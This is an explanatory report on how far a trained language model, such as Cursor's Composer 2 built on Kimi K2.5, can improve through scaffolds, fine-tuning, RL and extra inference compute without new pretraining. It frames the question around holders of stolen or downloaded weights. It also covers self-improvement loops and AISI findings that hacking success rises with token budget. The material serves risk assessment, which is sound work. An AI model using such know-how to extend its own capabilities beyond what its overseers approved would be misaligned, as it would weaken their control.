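# How Far AI Can Improve Without New Training Runs

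## What can change after a model has been trained

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and using the model afterwards does not change them. The same model can still do much better work a year later, because people can write better software around it, use more computing on each answer, attach a store of notes, or train it a little further. But a better network design or a cleaner collection of training text helps only when somebody trains a new model from the beginning, and few organisations have enough hardware to do that at the frontier.

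What can change after training matters to anyone who has a full copy of a strong model's weights but far less computing power than was used to train it. The holder might be a company that downloaded an openly released model, a state that bought a copy, or a thief. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so the holder could have the model work on improving itself. How far that could go depends on which improvements require training a new model.

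### The layers of a coding agent

Composer 2 is a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task by taking actions and looking at the results. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, released it in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built it from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had made public. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) reported that K2.5 derives from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2-Base. Composer 2 is therefore the result of several rounds of training by two companies.

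A model's training starts with a pretraining run, which begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some parts of the network, here 8 of 384 "experts", and uses about 32.6 billion weights. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so K2's pretraining took roughly 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

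Post-training covers every weight change after that. Cursor's share began with continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction, on data that was mostly code. Reinforcement learning (RL) followed. In RL, the training system picks a coding problem, has the agent attempt it several times in an isolated copy of a codebase, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that the agent is more likely to do what the better attempts did.

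Scoring requires a verifier, which can be a test suite, a program or another model acting as judge. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of the successor model, describes a way to get one. An agent deletes a feature from a working codebase with many tests, the model under training has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests are run to score the result.

The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and search procedure around the weights that turn a text predictor into an agent. Composer 2's scaffold lets the model read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The model requests an action, the scaffold executes it, and the output is added to the text the model reads on its next call. Training can blur the boundary between scaffold and weights. Cursor trained Composer 2 with RL inside the same scaffold that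 its customers use. It also trained the model to summarize its own progress when a session becomes too long for it to read at once, which a scaffold would otherwise handle with a separate prompt.

Inference compute is the computing spent when the model runs. It comes to about two operations per active weight per token, so a session in which Composer writes a million tokens costs around 7 × 10^16 operations. In money, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates between $0.06 and $0.70 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB200 servers, depending on how quickly each user wants the text. Ten thousand copies writing a million tokens a day each would need more than twelve years to use as much arithmetic as K2's pretraining. (That counts only what they write. Agents read a great deal too.)

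### Four tiers of improvement

It helps to sort improvements by what they require of the weights.

| Tier | What happens to the weights | Example with the trillion-parameter agent | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | Better prompts and tools, outside memory, longer or repeated attempts | 7 × 10^16 per million tokens written |
| Two | A small update | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of a firm's own code | 2 × 10^19 |
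| Three | Heavy RL or continued pretraining, starting from the old base | Cursor's training of Composer 2 | 10^25 |
| Four | A new pretraining run, from random weights | K2 itself; the larger model that Cursor is now training | 3 × 10^24; roughly 10^26 |

Tier two includes ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model briefly on chosen examples, often by adjusting a small added set of weights while the original trillion weights stay unchanged. It also includes test-time training, which adjusts some weights on the task at hand while the model is in use. Neither requires owning a data centre. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the company Thinking Machines, had added Kimi K2 to the models its customers can train. Someone who had stolen a model would find it harder to use such a service, because it trains only the models it offers.

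The figure for tier three rests on a remark by Cursor's Lee Robinson, made after users noticed traces of Kimi in Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports him saying that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If K2's pretraining alone took 3 × 10^24 operations, Cursor's part was at least three times that, and more if we include the compute Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5. Heavy post-training can therefore use more compute than the pretraining run it builds on. The tiers span many orders of magnitude, but tiers three and four overlap and differ in their starting point. Cursor inherited Moonshot's network, including its number of layers and experts and everything it had learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, whereas a new run can change all of these.

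A new run can also be larger, or use compute multipliers, which are discoveries that reduce the compute needed to reach the same quality by a given factor. Cursor says it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. By the estimate above, Composer 2's base and later training together used a little over 10^25 operations, so if Composer 2.5 used at least as much, the new model will need 10^26 or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, identifies pretraining as the stage most affected by policies on access to computing and data. It also notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, as Moonshot and Cursor did.

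The phrase "without retraining" can therefore describe very different kinds of change. An engineer might rewrite Composer's prompt, a firm might fine-tune K2 on its own code over a weekend, and Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same K2.5 checkpoint. All three could truthfully report a gain without a new pretraining run, but only the engineer left the weights unchanged. Cursor updated every weight, at a cost most holders of stolen or downloaded weights could not afford. It is hard to judge a claim about what AI can do "without retraining" without knowing which of these tiers it describes.

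### How the 2026 surveys draw the line

Three surveys from 2026 try to organize the fast-growing literature on self-improving systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest formal statement. It represents an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Running the agent produces a signal (a test result, a critique, a proposed edit), and an update rule turns the signal into a lasting change. The rule changes only Σ in scaffold improvement (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ) and only θ in foundation model improvement (Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ).

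Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement requires a lasting change. An agent that corrects a mistake halfway through a task doesn't meet it, because the correction changes only the agent's temporary state, which disappears when the task ends. Such corrections are still useful to someone who holds a model's weights, and spending more compute on each answer often amounts to making them.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, make the same distinction, calling the two kinds of change parametric and non-parametric. They describe each round of improvement as a process in which the system generates a candidate change, gets feedback on it, and then keeps or discards it. Changes that are kept become the starting point for the next round. The same steps apply to revising a prompt and revising a set of weights, though the resources needed to produce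 a candidate differ enormously.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies the methods in 1,250 papers differently, partly by when the change happens. It orders changes made in deployment by how long they persist. A refined answer is gone at the end of the episode, test-time training lasts a session, and edits to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. The deployment category therefore includes some weight updates, which Ren and colleagues would group with other changes to θ. The two schemes are compatible but serve different purposes. Neither shows which changes a model's holder has the resources to make. In Ren and colleagues' notation, a weekend's fine-tuning and Cursor's whole RL programme are both updates to θ, and a pretraining run hardly fits because it starts from random numbers rather than from θₜ. This report therefore uses four tiers.

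Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanisms that produce it. They find that nearly all published work is bounded, but acknowledge that outsiders can see the most advanced practice, inside the frontier companies, only through what those companies publish.

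### Stacking and compounding

Improvements stack when one is added on top of another, and they compound if each one also reduces the time or resources needed to find the next. People often confuse the two, but simple arithmetic shows the difference.

Suppose human engineers stack improvements to a research agent, finding one every 30 days, and each makes the agent 1.25 times as productive. After five improvements, on day 150, the agent is 1.25^5, or about three, times as productive as at the start. If the agent does the searching instead, each gain speeds up the next search. The intervals become 30, 24, 19.2, 15.4 and 12.3 days, so the agent reaches the same productivity on day 101, 49 days sooner. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the intervals would never total more than 150 days, which implies the absurd result of infinitely many improvements by day 150.

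Real searches get harder as the easy finds run out. If each improvement takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before but makes the agent only 1.25 times as fast, the intervals between improvements lengthen by 12 per cent each time. The fifth improvement comes on about day 191, compared with day 328 without the feedback, so the gains compound even as progress slows. Whether a loop accelerates or fades depends on whether the agent's speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires, a relationship that growth models of AI research are meant to capture.

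The example also overstates the benefit of stacking improvements, because the gains from two fixes for the same weakness will not multiply. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on systems that improve their own improvement process, points out that redundancy and the order of changes start to matter once a system alters both its scaffold and its weights. It also observes that in most existing systems the procedure that makes the improvements is a fixed program, so the system gets better at its tasks without changing how it improves.

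*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes a practical test that also suits other AI systems. It measures separately whether the system acts better and whether its new training procedure produces better learners. For the second measurement, the experimenter runs the improver once with the knowledge it has gathered from past repairs and once without it, using matched learners and budgets. If the knowledge helps, the procedures developed with it should produce better learners. In a stricter version, the improver revises itself under both conditions, and the revised improver must also outperform the version it came from. Knowledge is easy to withhold when it is stored in a prompt, a memory file or code, but the experiment needs a special design when training has spread the knowledge through the weights. Compounding will therefore be harder to demonstrate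 in tiers two and three than in tier one.

### The holder's problem

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an actor with strong weights but no frontier training compute will not necessarily see a loop of AI improving AI level off. It treats the system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and considers the set of modifications the system can reach. If that set stays fixed and quality has an upper bound, returns must diminish. But an agent that builds itself a better search tool or verifier may bring new modifications within reach, so frozen weights alone do not show that progress will level off. According to the paper, the weights plausibly still impose an ultimate ceiling. Where it lies is an empirical question, and it might not matter to an actor whose system is still far below it.

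The disagreement about tiers two and three is over what post-training does. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it draws out abilities the base model already has, and that bigger base models have more of them. The essay compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more within a season than from one chassis to the next. The essay also accepts that post-training can teach new skills with enough data, though it is difficult to know whether a skill is entirely new or was somewhere in the pretraining text. If post-training mostly elicits existing abilities, a model's holder has a finite stock to draw out, but if it mostly teaches new ones, improvement is limited more by data, verifiers and compute.

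Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers developers who can retrain, and examines whether the time this takes would stop an accelerating loop of AI improving AI or only slow it. Someone who has a model but can never retrain it is worse off. Judging how much worse requires a common measure of improvement. Researchers often use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made after training.

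The holder of a trained model also falls behind as others release stronger ones. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. By July it had announced K3, which Kimi presents as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights that same month. Anyone still improving K2.5 by then was working from a much smaller base model. But anyone with enough hardware to run K3 could expect to download it and get the benefit of a new pretraining run without paying for one. A thief can't upgrade this way if the stolen model has no public successor.

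## Measuring gains made without retraining

Rewriting a fixed model's prompt, giving it a calculator or letting it attempt every problem ten times can each raise its score on some test. But a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain on a coding test, and neither measures how far the model has caught up with a larger one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. The paper's estimates are three years old and mostly concern models of the GPT-3 and PaLM era, so they are now out of date. The unit is still in use, though, and most of the doubts the paper raised about it still apply.

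### From a test score to training compute

Within one family of models, scores on most tests rise as developers spend more compute on training. Plotting score against training compute gives a curve, and the method uses that curve to price an enhancement:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and record its score, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to the model and record the new score, p*.
3. Find the point on the curve where a model without the enhancement would score p*, and read off its training compute, C′.
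4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means the enhanced model scores as well as an unenhanced one trained with five times as much compute.

Davidson and colleagues reused published results and ran no experiments of their own. One of their sources was a 2021 study by Karl Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Cobbe's team had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On each test problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With this method, a GPT-3 with 6 billion weights outscored a GPT-3 with 175 billion weights fine-tuned to answer directly.

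Both models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute is the ratio of their sizes, which Davidson and colleagues put at 26. Because the small model beat the large one, 26 is a lower bound on the gain. Training the verifier took 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05 per cent of the pretraining total. Most of the extra compute is used at run time. Each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as before, since the system generates 100 solutions and rates them all.

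Often no larger model matches the enhanced model's score, so the gain has to be estimated from a fitted line. If multiplying training compute by k adds s points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of k^(g/s). For example, a later team improved the verifier by having people check each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, which added about 8 points. On the same test, 200 times more pretraining had added 20 points, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or a factor of about 8.

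### The 2023 estimates

The survey sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
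| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt shows the model how to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | The GSM8K verifier | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva, a PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

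Most of the estimated gains were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a summary under the same title that put the gain at 5 to 20 times more compute for under 1 per cent of the cost. Only the methods in the prompting and scaffolding rows leave the model's weights unchanged. The others belong to tier two, though Minerva is a borderline case because of the scale of its further training. A comparable run for K2, at a tenth of its pretraining compute, would take 3 × 10^23 operations, about fifteen thousand times the amount needed to fine-tune K2 on 100 million tokens.

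The gains also varied widely by task. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it had a translation tool. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the estimated gain was over 3,900, based on how often human judges preferred each model's answers to those of a fine-tuned baseline model. InstructGPT's training optimized for such preferences, and it gained nothing on many standard language tests.

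The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The estimate of 9 came from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Larger PaLM models were therefore weaker than they should have been, which made the gain from chain of thought look bigger. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with better-trained models from Anthropic and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, though these datasets involved less mathematics. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one.

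### Where the measure breaks down

A very large gain may only mean that extra training does little to raise scores on the test. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 15 points, with perhaps ten times the training compute, so the formula gives LATS a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 5 points, the gain would have been over 60 million. When a bare model can't attempt a task at all, as with most work that requires running code or browsing, the gain can't be calculated because there is no curve of scores against training compute.

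The fitted line also extends beyond any existing model. For Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, it gave a 1.2 million-fold gain when the model also took a majority vote among its own answers. Even the smallest PaLM took about 4 × 10^22 operations to train, and 1.2 million times that is over 4 × 10^28, several hundred times the estimate for the large model Cursor is now training. Davidson and colleagues themselves thought some of these figures implausible.

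In 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to models trained with RL to reason at length before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on a test of hard science questions. Estimates across several pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, but the thinking made outputs 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base, and warned that a very large gain can imply a pretraining run that would need more text than exists.

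The measure fails altogether near the top of a test, where the curve of accuracy against training is flat and can't show how much extra training would match a given gain. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer mathematics problems up to 15 times each and combined the results. Accuracy rose from 98 to 99.6 per cent, which took about 15 times as many tokens. Although the gain was only 1.6 points, it removed four-fifths of the errors.

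### What a better scaffold adds to a finished model

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured gains more directly by counting solved tasks. It wanted to know how much safety margin a developer should leave for improvements that others might make later, including people who had stolen the weights. Its 195 tasks covered programming, system administration, web research and estimation. GPT-4's base model solved 5 per cent of them in a simple scaffold. After OpenAI's post-training, it solved 30 per cent in the same scaffold, a gain about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

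METR then tried to raise the success rate by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight candidate actions at every step. The rate rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. On these numbers, a thief who takes a finished model gets most of the available gain with the weights, whereas someone with only the base model would have to do the post-training first.

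The 8-point gain may understate what a thief could add. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which probably adjusted a small share of the weights, while someone with the full model could train all of them. METR also left out obvious techniques and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The base model's 5 per cent may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for that model.

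Later comparisons also find that elaborate scaffolds add little to strong models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial scaffolds with METR's own by how long a task, measured in human working time, an agent could complete. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent of resamples.

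*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tests the layers of the harness one at a time on machine-learning competitions, with the model, hardware and time held fixed. Letting the model run commands and edit files, instead of only writing a script, gave by far the largest improvement. Search trees and teams of agents added no significant improvement after that. With the open model GLM 5.2, a single long session won medals in 62.5 per cent of competitions, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best specialised system tested. A specialised system came out ahead only with the smaller Gemma 4, and not clearly.

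*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant improvement. It used 50 tasks and two runs per task, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

One explanation is that newer models have the old enhancements built in. Developers now train on worked reasoning and tool use, so models do unprompted what once required a scaffold. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) documents this for chain of thought. Models from December 2023 usually answered a logic question with only "True" or "False", and did better when told to reason. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, tested in August 2024, already reasoned on their own and gained very little from the instruction. Applying the 2023 estimates to a current model would therefore count such gains twice.

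The pattern has exceptions, which matter to a holder with unusual tasks. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with a full commercial-grade one across ten open models. In repairing bugs, the full scaffold's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. But only the strongest models could make consistent use of it when writing a whole program from scratch. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also depends heavily on its scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that, with Kimi K3, a scaffold called openJiuwen beat the best alternative by 5.6 to 11.1 points on three sets of tasks. For four of the five models tested, however, the best scaffold varied between sets.

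Scores also don't measure how many tokens a system uses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved success rates by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A compute-equivalent gain would reflect little of that difference, even though a scaffold that uses fewer tokens could let someone short of hardware run many times more agents on the same machines.

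### Do separate gains multiply?

Two enhancements that are each worth 5 times more training compute are together worth 25 times more only if they fix different failures. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks out of 100, and each fivefold increase in training compute would add 10. A better testing tool and a second model that reviews the code each fix 10 of the 50 failures. If these are 20 different tasks, the agent reaches 70 and the combined gain is 25. If 8 of the tasks overlap, the agent reaches only 62 and the combined gain is 5^(12/10), or about 7.

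Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements usually yields much less than the product of their separate gains, but few papers had measured enhancements both alone and together, and the available results were mixed. Adding majority voting to Minerva's fine-tuning multiplied the estimated gain by about 700 on one mathematics test, MATH, but by 1.2 on another, GSM8K. Adding six enhancements one at a time to a billion-weight version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7 per cent to 12.2 per cent, although three of the six additions lowered the score slightly.

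*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 22 per cent right with tools alone, 33 per cent with reflection added and 43 per cent with structured reasoning as well, so the gains from these three parts accumulated. Adding memory made almost no difference, and then adding planning cut the score from 42 to 24 per cent. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, scored 0.2 points higher with all five parts than with tools alone. Most of the models were small and most settings had a single run of 100 questions, so the individual percentages are rough. But in every setting, some smaller set of parts did at least as well as all five.

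Hu and colleagues found that with stronger models, the gains from individual components only partly added up. On program-writing tasks with Qwen3.7-Max, better file tools alone added 4.6 points and specialised sub-agents alone added 5.9, a total of 10.5, but the full set of components added 7.4. Overlap between the gains may explain the shortfall, but the full set also included a component that compresses the agent's history, which lowered the score by 4.9 points when used alone.

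Components that address different weaknesses can work better together than alone. *Asclepius* (2026), a study of agents for clinical work, tested a self-revising scaffold, a library of skills and a set of sub-agents. The combination outperformed each component alone, both in taking critical actions and in acting on time. Of the components used alone, only the scaffold produced statistically significant gains.

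Any forecast of how capable a stolen or openly released model might become depends on how gains combine. A follow-up to the 2023 survey, written for SaferAI's risk-assessment work, tried to estimate how fast the total gain from enhancements grows over time, but it produced only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient. It recommended experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages converted into compute. The experiments by Liu and by Hu and colleagues provide some of the evidence on combining enhancements, but only for question answering, arithmetic and programming, and neither measures how the combined gain grows from year to year.

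## Spending more compute when the model runs

The most direct way to get more from a fixed model is to run it for longer or run more copies of it. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. A scaffold can have it attempt the same problem a hundred times and submit one attempt, or search step by step, using a verifier to score several possible next steps and continuing from the best. Many copies can also work as agents that split up a problem and message each other. None of these methods changes the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can use them. But every new problem requires the extra compute again.

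### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, so p = 0.02. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The chance of at least one success is about 50 per cent with 35 attempts and reaches 99 per cent with 228.

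If p is zero for a problem, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, and an average success rate can hide such problems. Suppose a model averages 2 per cent across ten problems. If p is 0.02 for every problem, 100 attempts at each should solve almost nine. If p is 0.2 for one problem and zero for the other nine, the same number of attempts will solve only one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper limit, and that real results fall below it whenever problems differ in difficulty.

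The shortfall can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024 that solves an average problem from the MATH set 27 per cent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. The actual success rates on individual problems give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts per problem, at least one was right on 98 per cent of the set, so the model had a tiny chance of solving most of those 44 problems on each attempt, and someone with a lot of hardware can make enough attempts to get a right answer.

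### Picking the right answer

A hundred attempts that include one right answer are useful only if someone can identify it. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can check a proof with a program such as Lean. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats finding a right answer and choosing it as separate resources: sampling supplies candidates, but choosing reliably among them requires a further signal, such as these checks. A research plan or business strategy may have no such signal.

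When right answers are rare, even a fairly good verifier lets the system down. At a 2 per cent success rate, 100 attempts contain on average 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about 5 wrong answers get through alongside the 2 right ones, and a random pick from the accepted answers is right only 29 per cent of the time. Iyengar gives the general rule. If the verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, then success on a problem can never exceed

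τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

no matter how many attempts the model makes. Cutting f from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit in the example from 29 to 67 per cent, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent raises it to 95. On hard problems, then, the holder of a model may do better to improve the tests than to buy more attempts.

A system with no verifier can put the attempts to a vote and choose the answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a one-billion-weight Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer turned up at least once for 88 per cent of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45 per cent, and voting stopped improving after about 64 attempts. When the most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make it more certain to win. Asking other models to judge the answers has a similar weakness, because they tend to miss the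 same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. A current model would find these problems easy, but it would meet the same limits on problems it finds hard.

A smarter search makes better use of the same number of tokens. In *Sketch-and-Verify* (2026), Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote outlines of several different programs, then several versions of each. At about 10,000 tokens per problem, this solved 91 per cent of a set of coding tasks, compared with 85 per cent for ten plain attempts. With far more tokens it reached 93 per cent, while plain sampling levelled off at 89. With 100 tasks, these differences are within the margin of error, though most of them favour the smarter search. But the larger Gemini Pro, answering each task once, did better and cost less than the small model's most expensive search.

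### How far longer runs go

Agents now spend most of their extra compute on long attempts, in which they can run code, notice an error and try something else. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. The team tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. It gave each model between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote, and let it resubmit its answer up to 999 times.

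| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

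Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already close to the extended ones. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points.

The model did much better on some tests when it was told after each try whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the team counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced.

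McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent. Newer models gained less from the split than older ones, and three of the newest scored lower with it on FrontierMath. Newer models apparently make better use of a long run, so with a current model it is usually better to let one agent keep working before starting others.

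Gains are steadiest on hacking tasks, where an agent can see at once whether an exploit has worked. AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 50 to 70 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens. On two simulated networks that an agent must break into step by step, AISI saw gains of up to 59 per cent when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

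Task length is another measure of this gain. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens complete 80 per cent of hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. An older model would have gained less, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows nearly in proportion to the time the task takes a human, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week's work.

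### Paying for reasoning at every use

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that when developers use RL to make a model reason at length, most of the benefit comes from the length. Epoch AI had attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement to the training and half to longer reasoning, but even with its reasoning switched off, that model wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord therefore compared the two models at equal length. On the hardest MATH problems, the older model scored 6 points lower, a gap Ord attributes to RL. Letting the newer model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82 per cent of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on a set of science questions and 92 per cent on a mock mathematics competition.

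The split comes from one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume that the newer was trained from the older. If it is roughly right, it makes a large difference to who pays. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but using 30 times as many tokens makes every question cost 30 times as much. RL was still important because it taught the model to make use of such long reasoning, so someone with only the base model couldn't gain the 28 points just by allowing longer answers.

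Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, though Epoch AI doubts Ord's estimate of how poorly RL training scales. The paper argues that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold per year. Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow, and that benchmarks tend to overstate how well small models trained to imitate large ones work in practice.

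Epoch AI's reply is less reassuring for someone limited to one model, because much of the fall in cost comes from new models that are smaller or reason more concisely. Both models in the FrontierMath example were new releases from OpenAI. Someone whose model's weights are fixed benefits only from cheaper chips and better software for running the model, unless somebody releases a better model to download.

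### The hardware for a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, is a good worked example because SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* measured how fast two kinds of Nvidia server run it.

The model must first fit in memory. A trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 500 gigabytes. A B200 chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the model with room to spare, and a standard server of eight can run two copies. The older H200 has 141 gigabytes. Four would hold the weights but leave little space for the text that each agent is working on, so SemiAnalysis used all eight for one copy.

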